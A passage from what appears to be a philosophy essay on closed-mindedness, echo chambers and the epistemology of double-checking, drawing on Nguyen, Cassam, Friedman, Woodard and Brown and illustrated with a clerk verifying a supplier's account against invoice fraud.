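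A stronger defense of closed-mindedness is that someone who knows a conclusion is false can infer that every argument for it is misleading, even without finding the mistake. But new evidence can weaken the grounds for a belief until it no longer counts as knowledge, and someone who dismisses all such evidence in advance won't notice when that happens.

The most serious objection to closed-mindedness is that it keeps a member of an echo chamber from learning the truth, just as it keeps a well-informed person from learning falsehoods. It would be better if only the well-informed person stayed closed-minded, but each thinks they are the well-informed one. Nguyen suggests intellectual playfulness, the habit of trying out other perspectives for fun. It can lead people out of an echo chamber even if they don't suspect they are in one.

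Refusing to be persuaded also has a downside for everyone else. Alexander accepts that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to fall for bad ideas, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic belief is wrong. He limits his own refusal to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. If he applied it to every subject, he couldn't learn anything that surprised him.

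### Checking what one already knows

A checker may also wonder whether to keep checking something she already knows. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, describes someone who turns off the stove, looks at the dial before leaving, comes back to feel the burner, calls a neighbor to confirm, and then calls a friend because the neighbor may not be trustworthy. This obviously wastes time, and Friedman argues that it is also a mistake about evidence, even if every check improves the evidence.

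In Friedman's view, people who inquire into a question are suspending judgment about it. The person with the stove believes it is off, suspends that belief to check, and then returns to it. This is reasonable for a while, but eventually the evidence is too strong to justify suspending judgment. Someone who has just been talking to Joe on the sofa can't reasonably be undecided about whether he is at the party. She doesn't say how many checks it takes to reach this point, and she allows that it may depend on the stakes.

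In *Why Double-Check?*, Woodard argues that people can check a belief without suspending it. A student who solves an equation and gets 15 may know the answer and still substitute 15 back in to become more confident. If checking destroyed knowledge, even briefly, this student would know less at the end of the exam than a less prepared classmate who had no time to check.

Woodard also points out that a second check can protect against a different kind of error. Biologists who have seen a structure through a light microscope may check it with an electron microscope, because the two instruments depend on different physical processes. Friedman would agree that repeating the same test soon stops helping. Changing the method matters even more when a thief controls the phone line.

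Some checks are useful even though the checker has nothing to learn, such as those an inspector makes at an announced rate to keep the other side obedient. Woodard calls double-checking "ersatz" when the person has no real question, as when someone looks up a ticket order only to reassure an anxious friend. She leaves aside the harder case of people who check because it is their duty. In a hostile setting, many of the most valuable checks may be ersatz, because their purpose is to influence the adversary.

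In *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Palmira argues that people ought to double-check whenever they get evidence that their own reasoning may be faulty. For example, a clerk who has misdialed twice this morning should confirm which number they called about an invoice. But an adversary can exploit an unlimited duty to double-check, because raising doubts about someone's judgment is much easier than settling them.

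*Checking and the Argument from Inquiry* discusses the philosopher Guido Melchior's claim that people who are checking something tend to think they don't know it. If he is right, an adversary who keeps asking for one more check can make the checker less sure of something without giving her any evidence against it.

### High stakes

The philosopher Jessica Brown imagines a surgeon who knows that the patient's left kidney has to come out. Most people think the surgeon should still check the chart again before operating. The simplest explanation is that knowledge isn't always enough to act on when a mistake would be terrible.

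Interest-relative theories of knowledge offer a different explanation, in which the stakes help determine whether someone knows something. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath propose that a person knows something only if it is rational for them to act as if it were true. On this view, if the surgeon ought to look at the chart first, she doesn't yet know which kidney to remove.

After a successful call, the clerk should pay the $200,000 invoice. If the invoice were for $5 million, the clerk shouldn't pay, because the remaining 0.6% chance of fraud would make the expected loss from paying about $30,700, far more than the $5,000 cost of abstaining. The evidence is identical in both cases, but an interest-relative theory may imply that the clerk knows the account is genuine only in the first. As Woodard notes, critics object that such a theory makes knowledge too unstable.

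Double-checking has been awkward for defenders of these theories. *Inquiry*, a chapter defending one of them, concedes that two natural replies to Brown weren't very successful. One was to deny that people like the surgeon know, and the other that they should check. Woodard's position is more modest than Brown's. She argues that people may double-check what they know but leaves open whether high stakes ever require it.

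Both sides can agree about what the clerk should do, so a firm can set a budget without settling the dispute. But it should be careful with the word "know". If an employee writes "we know this account is theirs" after checking it for a $2,000 payment, a colleague may rely on that note when a $5 million invoice arrives. If the note instead records who called which number, and when, the colleague can judge whether the old check is enough for the new payment.

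### Reasonable and wrong

Suppose the clerk calls the known number, gets the right answer, pays, and turns out to have paid a thief. The clerk didn't know the account was genuine, because it wasn't. But the clerk's belief that it was genuine was as reasonable as it would have been if true, since the evidence would have been the same.

A clerk who pays without calling is careless even if the account is genuine, because the expected benefit of calling far outweighs the time and effort. Whether a belief was reasonable depends on which checks were available and what the believer could tell about them at the time, not on whether the adversary succeeded.

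The same standard helps choose between Cassam's and Nguyen's explanations of Oliver. Cassam's fits better if Oliver skipped an easy check that he had no reason to distrust, and Nguyen's fits better if every source he had reason to trust told him that the check was a trap. Both can apply to the same person, who might choose his sources sensibly and then ignore their failed predictions.

Cassam could add that most people who come across Oliver's theory reject it, which suggests that something is wrong with Oliver. Nguyen could reply that those people were lucky enough to start out trusting better institutions. Comparing Oliver's character with theirs won't settle the disagreement unless it also accounts for whom each had learned to trust.

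Nguyen still expects people to respond to their mistakes. He adopts Wimsatt's term "error metabolism" for the ability to learn from errors and improve a rough theory. Once the firm discovers that a thief answered the supplier's phone, it needs to revise its estimate that only 5% of frauds pass a call, and the next clerk who relies on that estimate has less of an excuse. The firm can learn from this error only because the real supplier eventually asks for its money. Someone who accepts a false theory about ancient history may never encounter anything that reveals the mistake.
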